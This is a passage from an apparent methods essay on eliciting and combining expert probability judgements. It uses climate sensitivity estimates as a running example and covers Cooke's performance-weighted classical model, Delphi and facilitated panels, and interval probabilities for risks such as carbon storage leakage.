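This kind of display lets a decision maker check whether the disagreement matters. The CCSP draft recommends working through the decision once for each expert, because disagreements that seem deep sometimes don't change the conclusion. For example, a city might plan to rebuild its drains if further warming by 2050 is more likely than not to exceed 0.5 °C. The lowest median was 0.8 °C, so the city would rebuild whichever of the 14 experts it relied on. If the threshold were 1.3 °C, it would rebuild based on the highest median but not the lowest, and would have to decide whose reasoning it trusts or how much it would regret each mistake.

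Summarizing the chart's 14 rows is harder for someone writing a leaflet with room for only one sentence. The leaflet could truthfully say that every expert thought the world was at least as likely as not to warm by 0.8 °C or more between 2000 and 2050 if forcing rose moderately. That gives a common baseline, and a lay person who expected no warming would disagree with all 14 experts. But 0.8 °C is only the lowest of the experts' medians, and many readers will take it for the forecast. If the leaflet gives the full range of medians, 0.8 to 1.8 °C, it will sound like the range of possible outcomes, even though each expert thought warming could well be above or below his or her own median. Averaging would produce a neater sentence, with drawbacks that depend on how one averages and why the experts differ.

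Survey researchers face the same scoring problem here as in the radon example. The experts disagree about whether warming by 2050 will exceed 1.3 °C. The chart at least shows this disagreement, which an average of about 1.3 °C would have hidden.

### Do the experts have a single distribution in mind?

The interviews assume that each expert has definite degrees of belief to report. Millner, Calel and colleagues tested this assumption with bets in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (2012). They first asked 29 experts for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of climate sensitivity in the usual way. The results resembled those of Zickfeld and colleagues, and both were substantially higher than the 1995 results.

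The experts then chose between bets. Suppose an expert is indifferent between winning $50 if sensitivity is above her median and winning $50 if it is below. She is also indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue when a ball is drawn from an urn with 50 of each. Both pairs of choices imply a probability of one half, so she should be indifferent between betting on red and betting on a sensitivity above her median. If she strictly prefers the urn, no set of probabilities can describe her choices. Daniel Ellsberg had shown in 1961 that many people choose like this when the alternative is an urn with an unknown mixture of colours, preferring to bet on odds they know.

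Five of the 29 experts broke the rule at least once when betting on climate sensitivity, and nine broke it with Ellsberg's unknown urn. Three of those nine also broke it on climate, as did two of the other 20. If the two kinds of choice were unrelated, a link at least this strong would occur by chance about eight times in 100. For bets at the 95th percentile alone, the chance was between four and five in 100.

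With so few people, one expert choosing differently would have changed the result noticeably, and 24 of the 29 behaved as if an ordinary distribution did describe their beliefs about sensitivity. But it is plausible that the effect would appear at the upper end of the range, where experts have the least evidence because past temperature records constrain it least. A probability of 0.2 for a sensitivity above 4.5 °C may be a less firm judgement than a median of 3 °C from the same person, even though the chart shows both as equally definite. Millner and colleagues suggest that such experts might do better to give ranges of probability, provided a test like theirs has first shown that single probabilities don't fit.

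### How the range narrowed

Around the turn of the century, the evidence left a wide range of possible values for climate sensitivity. Andronova and Schlesinger (2001) ran a simple climate model 80,000 times with 16 versions of past forcing and compared the results with temperature records since 1856. According to the CCSP draft, their 90 per cent interval for climate sensitivity was 1.0 to 9.2 °C.

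Much of the difficulty is arithmetical. The feedback parameter is the extra energy the planet sends back to space for each degree of warming. (Climate scientists write it as a negative number, but only its size matters here.) Climate sensitivity is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂ divided by this parameter. From studies of individual processes, such as clouds and water vapour, Sherwood and colleagues (2020) estimated the parameter at 1.30 W/m² per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With a forcing of 4.0 W/m², the central value gives a sensitivity of 3.1 °C. One standard deviation more feedback gives 4.0/1.74 = 2.3 °C, and one less gives 4.0/0.86 = 4.7 °C. A symmetric distribution for the feedback parameter therefore produces a skewed distribution for sensitivity, with a long upper tail.

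Sherwood's team, which included both Marvel and Webb, shortened the tail by combining that process evidence with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from ancient climates. They used Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior (a distribution for the parameter before one looks at the data) by the likelihood, a measure of how well each value accounts for the data. The likelihoods from independent lines of evidence are multiplied together, so a value remains plausible only if it is compatible with every line. The process evidence alone gives a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between about 2.3 and 4.7 °C. With all the evidence combined, the team gave almost the same interval a probability of 90 per cent.

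The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) used the same kinds of evidence but did not multiply their likelihoods together. It assessed how far each line of evidence supported the range on its own.

| Assessment | Middle two-thirds | Middle 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues (2020), main calculation | 2.6 to 3.9 °C | 2.3 to 4.7 °C |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment (2021) | 2.5 to 4.0 °C | 2.0 to 5.0 °C |

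The IPCC's previous assessment, in 2013, gave a "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, twice as wide as the new one. Marvel and Webb explain that the IPCC had only "medium confidence" in the upper limit, largely because the separate lines of evidence did not all support the same limit.

Estimates from the last ice age show how much room for judgement was left. About 21,000 years ago the world was colder, with large reflective ice sheets and less greenhouse gas. Sherwood and colleagues took the cooling to be 5 °C and the forcing to be −8.4 W/m², which implies a feedback of 1.7 and a sensitivity of about 2.4 °C. In the same year Tierney and colleagues estimated 6.1 °C of cooling from a forcing of −6.8 W/m², which implies a feedback of 1.1 and a sensitivity of about 3.6 °C. Marvel and Webb warn that Tierney's estimate may be too cold and too confident, since it relies on a single climate model. They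 still use it to show that two defensible readings of the same period can put the 90 per cent interval for sensitivity at 1.2 to 3.7 °C or at 2.6 to 4.7 °C.

Multiplying likelihoods can also mislead when lines of evidence disagree, which Marvel and Webb call the Twin Peaks problem. If the ice age points to one value and recent warming to another, the combined likelihood is concentrated in the small overlap between them, and the answer looks very precise. That precision is real if both lines measure the same thing, but spurious if, say, feedbacks work differently in a cold world. Marvel and Webb compared a model in which feedbacks differ in a cold world with one in which they stay the same. Sherwood's ice-age figures favoured different feedbacks by a factor of 1.33, and Tierney's favoured the same feedbacks by a factor of about 1.08. Neither factor is large enough to persuade anyone who already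 had a firm view.

### The earlier judgements in hindsight

The 2010 panel looks rather too worried about very high sensitivity. If we split the IPCC's 2021 ranges as Zickfeld and colleagues split the earlier one, the probability of more than 4 °C is about 0.17 and that of more than 5 °C about 0.05. The probability of more than 4.5 °C is therefore between these values, but ten of the 14 experts had put it above 0.17. This does not prove them wrong, because they lacked the evidence of the following decade, and a person can reasonably lower a probability from 20 to 8 per cent after learning more. In some of the alternative calculations by Sherwood and colleagues, the top of the 90 per cent interval rose to 5.7 °C.

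The panel was probably too pessimistic about research. Most members expected only modest progress over 20 years, but the IPCC halved its likely range within 11 years. The comparison is imperfect because the experts were describing their own uncertainty, while the IPCC range is a joint judgement.

Expert estimates of climate sensitivity rose between the 1995 and 2010 interviews, and later assessments lowered the upper end of the range, so opinion did not converge steadily. Because the interview panels had different members, the rise could reflect new evidence or the choice of experts.

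Recent work mostly makes high sensitivity look less likely. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, found that estimates fall when they account for where the ice-age cooling occurred, because the same average cooling can produce different feedbacks depending on its location. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, studied clouds, the subject that all 14 experts had put first in 2010. They used observations of how much of the world's cloud is ice rather than liquid water, and concluded that sensitivity is moderate.

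Allowing for where warming occurs also changes the estimate from the modern record, but in the opposite direction. Marvel and Webb's full calculation from recent warming gives a most likely feedback of 1.53, or a sensitivity of 2.6 °C. This differs from the rough figure of 3.3 °C above because the calculation uses the whole lopsided distribution of forcing. Once they allow for the geographical pattern of recent warming, the feedback falls to 1.0 and the sensitivity rises to 4 °C. They add that this correction, which they took from Sherwood and colleagues, may be too large. They still describe the range for climate sensitivity as large.

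Marvel and Webb also write that Sherwood's assessment, the IPCC's and nearly all earlier ones were not necessarily transparent about how the experts handled their disagreements. The 2021 range is much better informed than the 14 distributions of 2010, but nobody building a reference model can look up what each expert behind it thought.

### Why the estimates could converge

It helped that everyone was estimating the same quantity, the equilibrium warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide over its pre-industrial level. That is the definition in *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2*, a comparison of simple climate models that took its sensitivity range from Sherwood and colleagues. The transient climate response is a different quantity, the warming at the moment of doubling if carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year. *High-resolution (1 km) Köppen-Geiger maps for 1901–2099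 based on constrained CMIP6 projections* gives the IPCC's likely range for it as 1.4 to 2.2 °C. If a survey respondent says that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 °C, that answer is well inside the transient range but below the likely range for equilibrium warming. Two experts using different definitions could therefore disagree about the answer even if they agreed about the climate.

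The experts also shared a physical framework. Whatever they thought about clouds or ice sheets, they all accepted that warming continues until the planet loses as much energy as it absorbs. Within that framework, experts can often turn a disagreement about structure into a disagreement about a number. Marvel and Webb suggest that an expert who sees no reason to include an extra effect should give it a distribution packed tightly around zero, which the expert can do without first winning the argument about the diagram.

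New data could then be applied to something definite. Satellite and ocean measurements improved, the planet kept warming, and researchers produced new reconstructions of the ice age. This evidence was relevant because climate sensitivity is, at least roughly, a fixed property of the physical world, so evidence from 21,000 years ago bears on the next century. The CCSP draft contrasts such quantities with social and technological ones, which need not stay constant and often depend on one another. Past trends in the cost of a technology are less useful for predicting its future cost than past climates are for predicting future warming.

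Evidence brings experts together only if their initial distributions are broad enough. Marvel and Webb illustrate this with three imaginary experts. A and B begin with different but broad distributions for the feedback parameter, apply Sherwood's evidence, and end up with almost the same distribution. C begins nearly certain that the parameter is 3, which would make climate sensitivity about 1.3 °C, and the evidence hardly changes C's distribution. Marvel and Webb would give all the experts equal weight at the start, then adjust each weight by how probable that expert's initial distribution had made the evidence, which leaves C with almost no influence.

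C loses weight for having expected different evidence, and would have lost it even if a dozen other experts had agreed with C. By the same rule, a lone expert whose narrow distribution matched the evidence would have gained weight. The rule therefore differs from what Morgan warns against, which is discounting a lone dissenter who may have the physics right. It is harder to defend if C disputes the model used to interpret the evidence, because C's distribution would then be scored with an equation that C does not accept.

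## Whether to combine the experts into one estimate

Marvel and Webb's rule is a form of pooling, which means using a formula to combine several experts' judgements into one. Researchers have practical reasons to pool, since a survey question needs one correct answer, a leaflet has room for one figure, and a computer model takes one distribution for each input. But Morgan prefers to show the range of judgements, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view if the experts rely on very different models of the science. The mathematician Roger Cooke has worked since the 1980s on a method for combining experts' judgements well.

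### Averaging two opposed experts

The usual formula is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

Here fᵢ(x) is the probability density that expert i gives to the value x. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1, so equal weights are each 1/n.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, plot two experts who disagree completely about a percentage. Expert 1's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 15 and 25. Expert 2's are 40, 50 and 60. If we spread each expert's probability evenly between these points, and between the outer points and the limits of 0 and 100, the equal-weight pool looks like this:

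| True percentage | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 95.0% | 3.1% | 49.1% |
| 25 to 40 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 40 to 60 | 1.3% | 90.0% | 45.7% |
| 60 to 100 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

The pool has two peaks with almost no probability between them. Its mean is about 33 and its median about 35, both in the range that each expert considers very unlikely.

The full pooled curve is less misleading than its mean, but it doesn't show whether the experts disagree or are each unsure. Two experts who each thought the low and high ranges equally likely would produce much the same curve as one who favored the low range and one who favored the high.

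Averaging the experts' percentiles gives a confident-looking forecast that neither expert thinks likely. The averaged 5th percentile is 22.5 and the 95th is 42.5, but expert 1 gives the interval between them a probability of only 12 per cent, and expert 2 gives it 13 per cent. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call averaging percentiles a common and rather severe mistake. It is equivalent to taking a harmonic mean of the experts' densities at matching percentiles. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert*, tested harmonic pooling on 33 panels that had answered questions with known answers. For 18 of them, the pooled percentiles fit the known answers badly enough to be rejected at the usual 5 per cent level.

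Even a researcher who wants only a single best figure does better to pool the experts' distributions first and then take the median. Across 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave an error about 29 per cent larger than taking the median of the equal-weight pool.

An equal-weight pool needs only a quantity that all the experts understand in the same way and a full distribution from each expert. It doesn't need test questions with known answers, but without them nobody can check whether the pool is any good.

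### Pooling before or after the calculation

Many risk estimates come from multiplying or otherwise combining several inputs. Suppose a harm equals x times y, and two experts give these values:

| | x | y | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of each input | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Both experts put the harm at 4. An analyst who averages x, averages y and then multiplies the averages gets 6.25, which is more than 50% higher. Scoring a survey against 6.25 would count an answer of 4 as wrong, even though both experts gave that answer.

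This pattern is easy to find, because experts who explain the same observation often compensate for a high value of one factor with a low value of another. In energy-balance estimates of climate sensitivity, for example, an expert who believes aerosol cooling is weak needs a sensitivity of about 2.4 °C to explain past warming of 1.03 °C, while one who believes it is strong needs about 5.6 °C. If we average their sensitivities and their forcings separately, the same energy-balance equation gives past warming of 1.23 °C, which contradicts both experts and the measured warming.

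Morgan's rule is never to combine experts' distributions if the result will be an input to a non-linear model. The product x × y is non-linear, so following his rule would have prevented the error. Using whole distributions instead of averages would not have helped. The pooled distributions for x and y each put half their probability on 1 and half on 4. Drawing x and y independently gives a product of 1 a quarter of the time, 4 half the time and 16 a quarter of the time. The mean is still 6.25, and half the probability is on 1 and 16, which both experts reject.

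But the rule doesn't quite identify the cause, because linear models can also mislead. If the harm were x + y, both experts would say 5, and the averaged inputs would also give 5. Independent draws from the pools, however, would give 2 a quarter of the time and 8 another quarter, so the mean would be correct but the spread would be spurious.

The rule is too strict in another respect. Suppose the harm is x² and the experts disagree only about x. The pooled distribution for x gives a harm of 1 or 16 with equal probability, the same result as calculating each expert's harm first and then pooling. We would go wrong only if we reduced the pool to its mean of 2.5 before squaring.

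The damage comes from separating answers that belong together or replacing a distribution with its mean too early. An analyst avoids both by running the whole calculation separately for each expert and pooling only the final outputs. Both outputs in the table are 4, so the pooled estimate is 4 whatever the weights. *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2003) likewise recommends analysing scientists' rival models separately before combining the results.

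Pooling the outputs also limits how the reference model can be used. A and B agree about the size of the harm but would probably recommend different remedies, since A thinks y is the larger factor and B thinks x is. The pooled output can serve as a baseline for lay people's beliefs about the size of the harm, but not about its causes.

The method also needs every expert to supply a complete set of inputs. A radon panel could not do this if its geologist knew only about soil and its epidemiologist only about lungs. In that case, the analyst has to take each input from the experts who know about it, and should ask them whether a high value of one input would change their estimate of another.

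### Keith's warning flag

David Keith, who had interviewed the 16 climate scientists with Morgan, soon afterwards questioned why analysts wanted a combined answer at all. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith 1996), he argues that analysts who have difficulty combining opinions should take it as a warning and look for another kind of analysis instead of a better formula.

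Keith's reason is that too much climate policy analysis was in effect making tools for a benevolent world dictator who would weigh all the costs against all the benefits. Such an analysis runs from emissions through to damages and needs one figure at every step, so where the experts disagree it has to combine their estimates. No such dictator exists, and the real audience is many governments and groups whom climate change affects differently. A single chain of pooled figures tends to leave those differences out. Keith expects narrower analyses to be more robust and to depend less on combined opinion. Morgan likewise lists standard assumptions that fail for climate change, including the assumption that a single public decision maker faces a single problem within one political system.

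The argument is weaker when a single body has to make a decision. An authority responsible for a dike must choose a height, and any height implies some view of the flood risk. Most of Cooke's panels worked for such clients. A study of public beliefs is closer to Keith's case, because its readers have different purposes and none of them has to act on the pooled figure.

Difficulty is a matter of degree, so a researcher needs some way to notice it. One option is to score the survey under two or three reasonable pooling formulas. In the radon example, the householder's answer was right under the ordinary mean but wrong under the geometric mean, which is a good reason not to score that question against any pooled estimate.

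### Cooke's classical model

How to weight the experts depends on what the pool is for. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes several aims. A census tries to reflect how views are distributed among all the experts in a field. The paper quotes advice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that, for this purpose, an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. A political consensus gives equal weight to experts from each interested group.

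Cooke aims for what he calls rational consensus, in which the experts and the client commit to a scientific method for combining the experts' estimates before anyone knows the result. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method violated some requirement of science, but nobody has to adopt the result as a personal belief.

A panel that Morgan has recruited to cover every school of thought can't show how common each school is, so a reference model can't treat it as a census. Cooke's classical model avoids this problem by weighting experts according to their results on a test.

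#### The test questions

Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for test quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable as test quantities because, according to Cooke and Goossens, performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field.

Predictions within the subject make the best test questions. Hanea and Nane imagine asking experts in November 2019 what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The test could ask for the percentages from 2015 to 2018, if their only source is an official report due in December. When the subject has no data, analysts use data from a closely related one. For a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, they used data on the same parasite in another species and on a related parasite in the same species. Cooke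 originally recommended eight to ten test questions, but Hanea and Nane want at least 15.

#### The two scores

If an expert's percentiles are right, about 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent between the 5th and the 50th, 45 per cent between the 50th and the 95th, and 5 per cent above that. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares that actually fall in these four intervals on N questions. The mismatch is

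D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. On ten questions, the best possible split is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives D = 0.89 and a score of 0.83. A score near zero means that the expert's percentiles are almost certainly wrong.

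The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. For each question, the analyst adds up p ln(p/u) over the four intervals, where p is the interval's probability and u is the fraction of the range it covers, then averages the totals over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who places the three percentiles at 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who places them at 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

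An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose pool does best on the same two scores. Three invented experts with ten test questions and a cut-off of 0.05 would get these weights:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
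|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Q | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| R | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

R gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. Calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores differ by much less, so narrow ranges can't compensate for being wrong. The cut-off also encourages honesty. Cooke proved that, over a long run of questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe.

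The difference between P and Q is less meaningful. Hanea and Nane derive the two calibration scores from experts whose answers differed only in four medians, where the expert in Q's position was exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the median, so those four exact answers make the split lopsided and lower the score. They consider both experts well calibrated and advise against reading much into such differences, but the weighting formula gives Q less than half of P's weight.

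Weights don't remove the problem of opposed experts either. If P were expert 1 and Q were expert 2 in the earlier percentage example, the weighted pool would have a mean of about 27, which is still in the gap between their estimates.

#### A panel on office rents

Cooke and Goossens report one case in which the client later learned the answers to the real questions. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated rents for an investment firm's properties. The 16 test questions were about published office rents in large Dutch cities. One portfolio manager had a calibration score of 0.33, and the other four experts scored between 0.00006 and 0.15. The method gave all the weight to the manager who scored 0.33.

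A year later, the firm's actual rents were available. Across the test questions and the rents, 31 quantities in all, the chosen manager's calibration score was 0.82 and the equal-weight pool's was 0.005. The manager did much better, but rents in one country tend to move together, so the 31 quantities amount to fewer than 31 separate tests. On the test questions, the equal-weight pool's medians were slightly closer to the truth than the manager's. The classical model does not measure this, because it scores the whole range rather than the distance between the best estimate and the truth.

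The result was also sensitive to the choice of test questions. When Cooke and Goossens removed the questions one at a time, eight of the 16 removals changed the pool about as much as the experts differed from one another.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels that had used test questions. In 27 of them, the performance-weighted pool had a better combined score (calibration times information) than both the equal-weight pool and the best single expert. In another 15, the performance-weighted pool gave all the weight to the best single expert, so the two were identical. The equal-weight pool scored highest on one panel, and the best expert scored higher than both pools on two. On one panel, about radioactive material in soil, every expert and every pool had a calibration score of about 0.0001, and no choice of weights could help.

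These comparisons are biased towards performance weighting because they use the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst uses some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the pool. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes how several authors attempted this after the 2008 database appeared and soon disagreed about whether performance weighting kept its advantage.

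The dispute was partly about data and software. Cooke compared the scores that Lin and Cheng had reported with the published ones and found large discrepancies in both directions. Lin and Cheng had a combined score of 0.95 for a groundwater panel, where the published figure was 2.11, and 2.53 for a panel on sulphur trioxide, where it was 0.55. For six of their 28 studies, he could not tell which panel they meant. Correcting the discrepancies would therefore not automatically favour either side.

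Cooke also found that a program by Flandoli and colleagues chose the weights incorrectly. For two of their panels, he could compare its results with those from a program that Eggstaff and colleagues had written and checked against the standard software. On a panel about Vesuvius, performance weights scored slightly higher than equal weights with the faulty program (0.377 to 0.365) but much lower with the checked one (0.231 to 0.380). On the other panel, performance weights scored higher with both programs.

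Cooke and colleagues made the largest comparison here, covering 49 later panels with 516 experts. They set the weights on 80 per cent of each panel's test questions and judged the pools on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a panel with ten questions. Performance weights had the higher combined score on 42 of the 49 panels.

Performance weights won because they produced narrower distributions. Their average calibration score was 0.43, which was worse than the 0.54 for equal weights. Equal weights did this well even though only 133 of the 516 experts would have passed a test at the 5 per cent level. Averaging experts who are each overconfident, but about different values, produces a wide distribution that often contains the true value.

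Which pool is better therefore depends on how it will be used. A client sizing a dike may accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range. False precision is a bigger risk for a researcher who plans to tell members of the public that they are mistaken, so for that purpose the same results give some support to equal weights.

Cross-validation can also show that the method works in general without showing that a given set of weights is right. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Seven of the experts each had a weight that ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions were used to set the weights.

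For this reason, Cooke and colleagues also tested directly whether experts differ in skill. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, creating artificial experts with no consistent ability. The real panel's average calibration exceeded that of 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if the experts differed only by luck.

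This is strong evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others. It doesn't prove that ten questions are enough to identify them, or that their advantage extends to the question of interest. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels could still consist of experts who are equally good or equally bad.

All this takes considerable effort, though not a prohibitive amount. According to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, the World Health Organization completed a study of food-borne disease in 2016 with 74 experts on 134 panels. Finding relevant test questions is harder. Questions about leaks from a carbon store over centuries, or about a catastrophe caused by AI, will not be answered in time, so the test would have to use related questions whose relevance the experts might dispute. Cooke and Goossens accept that rational consensus is not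 feasible without suitable test questions, and that the analyst should then pursue one of the other aims instead.

Good scores also aren't enough to settle a disagreement about structure. An expert who judges quantities well can still draw the wrong arrows in a causal diagram, so weighting rival causal models is a separate task.

### Delphi rounds and facilitated panels

Experts can also combine their estimates themselves. In a Delphi study, a method from the RAND Corporation, they answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons, and the experts may then revise their own. This repeats until the answers agree or stop changing. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior expert to dominate and easier for experts to change their minds without embarrassment.

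Suppose five experts first estimate a percentage at 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60. After seeing the summary, they answer 8, 10, 10, 12 and 20. The mean has fallen from 20 to 12, and the range has shrunk from 55 points to 12. The fifth expert may have misread the question at first, in which case the second round is an improvement, or she may have known something the others did not and given way because her answer looked odd. The figures are the same either way, so the coordinator has to keep the first answers and ask for reasons.

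In a facilitated panel, as in the SHELF and IDEA protocols, the experts discuss those reasons with each other. If a SHELF panel can't agree on a single distribution, later versions of SHELF use an average. In IDEA, the analyst pools the experts' second private estimates using equal weights or Cooke's weights.

Hanea and colleagues see a practical benefit in discussion even when it barely changes the experts' estimates. Discussion can reveal that the experts have understood a question differently, in time for the organisers to rewrite it. It also brings out the evidence behind each answer, which helps in drawing the diagram.

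Discussion doesn't always cause the overconfidence that the CCSP report warned about. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of coastal bays in New Zealand, found that experts were more consistent with one another and less certain after discussion. That is a good outcome if they heard about risks they had overlooked. But experts who have talked are no longer independent, so five matching answers are weaker evidence after a discussion than before it.

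There is little direct evidence on whether the group's answer is more accurate. Hanea and colleagues know of only one study that has checked SHELF against known answers. It had three experts, and the group's judgement was better than any expert's initial judgement. Hanea and colleagues add that cross-validation is impossible for a negotiated distribution, because the analyst can't rerun the conversation with some questions left out.

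A facilitated panel therefore needs a skilled facilitator and a written record of every private answer, preferably from before and after the discussion. Test questions are as useful here as in Cooke's method. If the experts answer them privately, discuss them and answer again, the researcher can see whether the discussion made their answers more accurate or only more similar.

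## Reporting ranges: leakage from carbon storage

A researcher who distrusts every pooled figure can report an interval instead. But the same two numbers can describe quite different states of knowledge. Suppose a report puts the chance of a leak from an underground store of carbon dioxide between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Any of these situations could lie behind it:

- One geologist is unsure what share of such stores leak. She is 90 per cent sure that it lies between the two limits, and her best estimate is 1 in 1,000.
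- Two geologists disagree. One is confident of 1 in 10,000 and the other of 1 in 100.
- One geologist declines to give a single probability. In her view the evidence rules out anything below 1 in 10,000 or above 1 in 100, but gives no reason to prefer one value in between.

So an interval can show one expert's uncertainty, the spread between experts, or a probability that is itself an interval. Which one it shows affects how researchers should score a lay answer of 1 in 1,000. That answer matches the best estimate of the geologist who is unsure, but it contradicts both geologists who disagree with each other. The geologist who declines to pick a number has no grounds for calling it right or wrong. Researchers can use an explicit range as a baseline only if they state which of these meanings they intend.

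### Probabilities with a lower and an upper limit

The interval probability is the least familiar of the three. *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) explains it with an urn of white, black and red marbles. A third of the marbles are white, and nobody knows how the rest divide between black and red. The probability of drawing black could be anywhere from 0, if there are no black marbles, to 2/3, if there are no red ones. These limits are its lower and upper probabilities. If the urn were known to hold a third of each colour, the probability of black would be exactly 1/3, which is a much stronger claim.

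To calculate the limits, one divides a total belief of 1 among sets of outcomes. Here the set {white} gets 1/3 and the set {black, red} gets 2/3. If m(A) is the belief given to set A, then for any outcome X

lower(X) = the sum of m(A) over all sets A that lie wholly inside X,

upper(X) = the sum of m(A) over all sets A that overlap X.

| Marble drawn | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
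| White | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| White or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or red | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The limits can also be read as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least she would accept for selling one. For the urn, a cautious person would pay nothing for a ticket on black and would want at least 67 cents to sell one. Someone with a single probability for the event would buy and sell at the same price.

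In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) used this approach to ask climate scientists about five large changes that warming could set off by 2200, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. They accepted intervals because they thought the data and the understanding of the processes were too poor for precise answers. Intervals also reduce the bias that can arise when people give a catastrophe some probability merely because an interviewer has mentioned it. An expert can express both concern and doubt by giving a range from 0 to 0.3.

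Of the 52 scientists who took part, 43 gave probabilities. A third of their intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and several covered nearly all of it. Even so, for each of the five changes, most of the scientists who answered set their lower limit above 0.1 for warming above 4 °C. The team pooled the answers and calculated a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the changes, which was 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4 °C and 0.56 for warming above 4 °C.

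In its press release, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported the 0.16 as the scientists' estimate that at least one system would tip "with a one in six chance". A reader would take that for their best estimate, but it was the lowest figure that their answers allowed.

Some of the width in a pooled interval comes from not knowing which experts are more reliable. Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower limits and the upper limits separately. They had no test of the scientists' reliability, so they repeated the calculation with varying weights. Suppose three experts give intervals of 0 to 0.3, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9. With equal weights, the pooled interval is 0.20 to 0.60. If each weight may be up to 50 per cent above or below one third, the interval widens to 0.13 to 0.70, and if each may vary by up to 100 per cent, it widens to 0.07 to 0.80. Reporting all three pooled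 intervals lets readers separate the experts' own vagueness from the analyst's doubts about them.

A modelling study can report a single number instead of an interval. For *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, researchers ran a model of four of these systems with 11,000 combinations of uncertain settings. They reported the risk as the percentage of runs in which at least one system tips. This percentage depends on the ranges from which they drew the settings.

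Millner and colleagues accept the case for intervals but object to how Kriegler's team collected them. The questionnaire was designed on the assumption that experts hold interval beliefs, but a scientist with a definite probability of 0.3 might enter 0.1 and 0.5 simply because the form has two boxes. In Millner's own study, scientists' bets on climate sensitivity suggested that a single distribution misstates what some of them believe. The team found no sign that scientists with wide distributions broke the betting rule more often than those with narrow ones. With 29 people the test was weak, but it suggests that asking experts to widen their distributions would not capture this kind of doubt. Climate sensitivity is one of the most studied quantities in climate science, and Millner's team expects single distributions to fail more often for quantities that scientists understand less well,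 which surely include leakage over the next 500 years.

### Intervals that respect every school of thought

Ha-Duong's main concern is what happens when the experts belong to rival schools. An average favours the view with the most supporters, and Ha-Duong argues that a theory should stand on its merits. The proposed alternative has three steps, which the paper applies to the 16 climate scientists whom Morgan and Keith had interviewed by 1995:

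1. Sort the experts into schools. Three of the 16 thought that a doubling of carbon dioxide might cool the planet. Four ruled out cooling but allowed for very strong warming, eight ruled out both extremes, and one was certain that climate sensitivity was below 1.5 °C.
2. Within each school, keep what the members' beliefs have in common, without counting shared evidence twice.
3. Across schools, assume only that at least one is right, and keep open everything that any school allows.

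| Climate sensitivity | Average of the 16 | Combined by school |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 °C | 0.23 to 0.24 | 0 to 1 |
| 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 0.65 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 4.5 °C | 0.11 | 0 to 0.61 |

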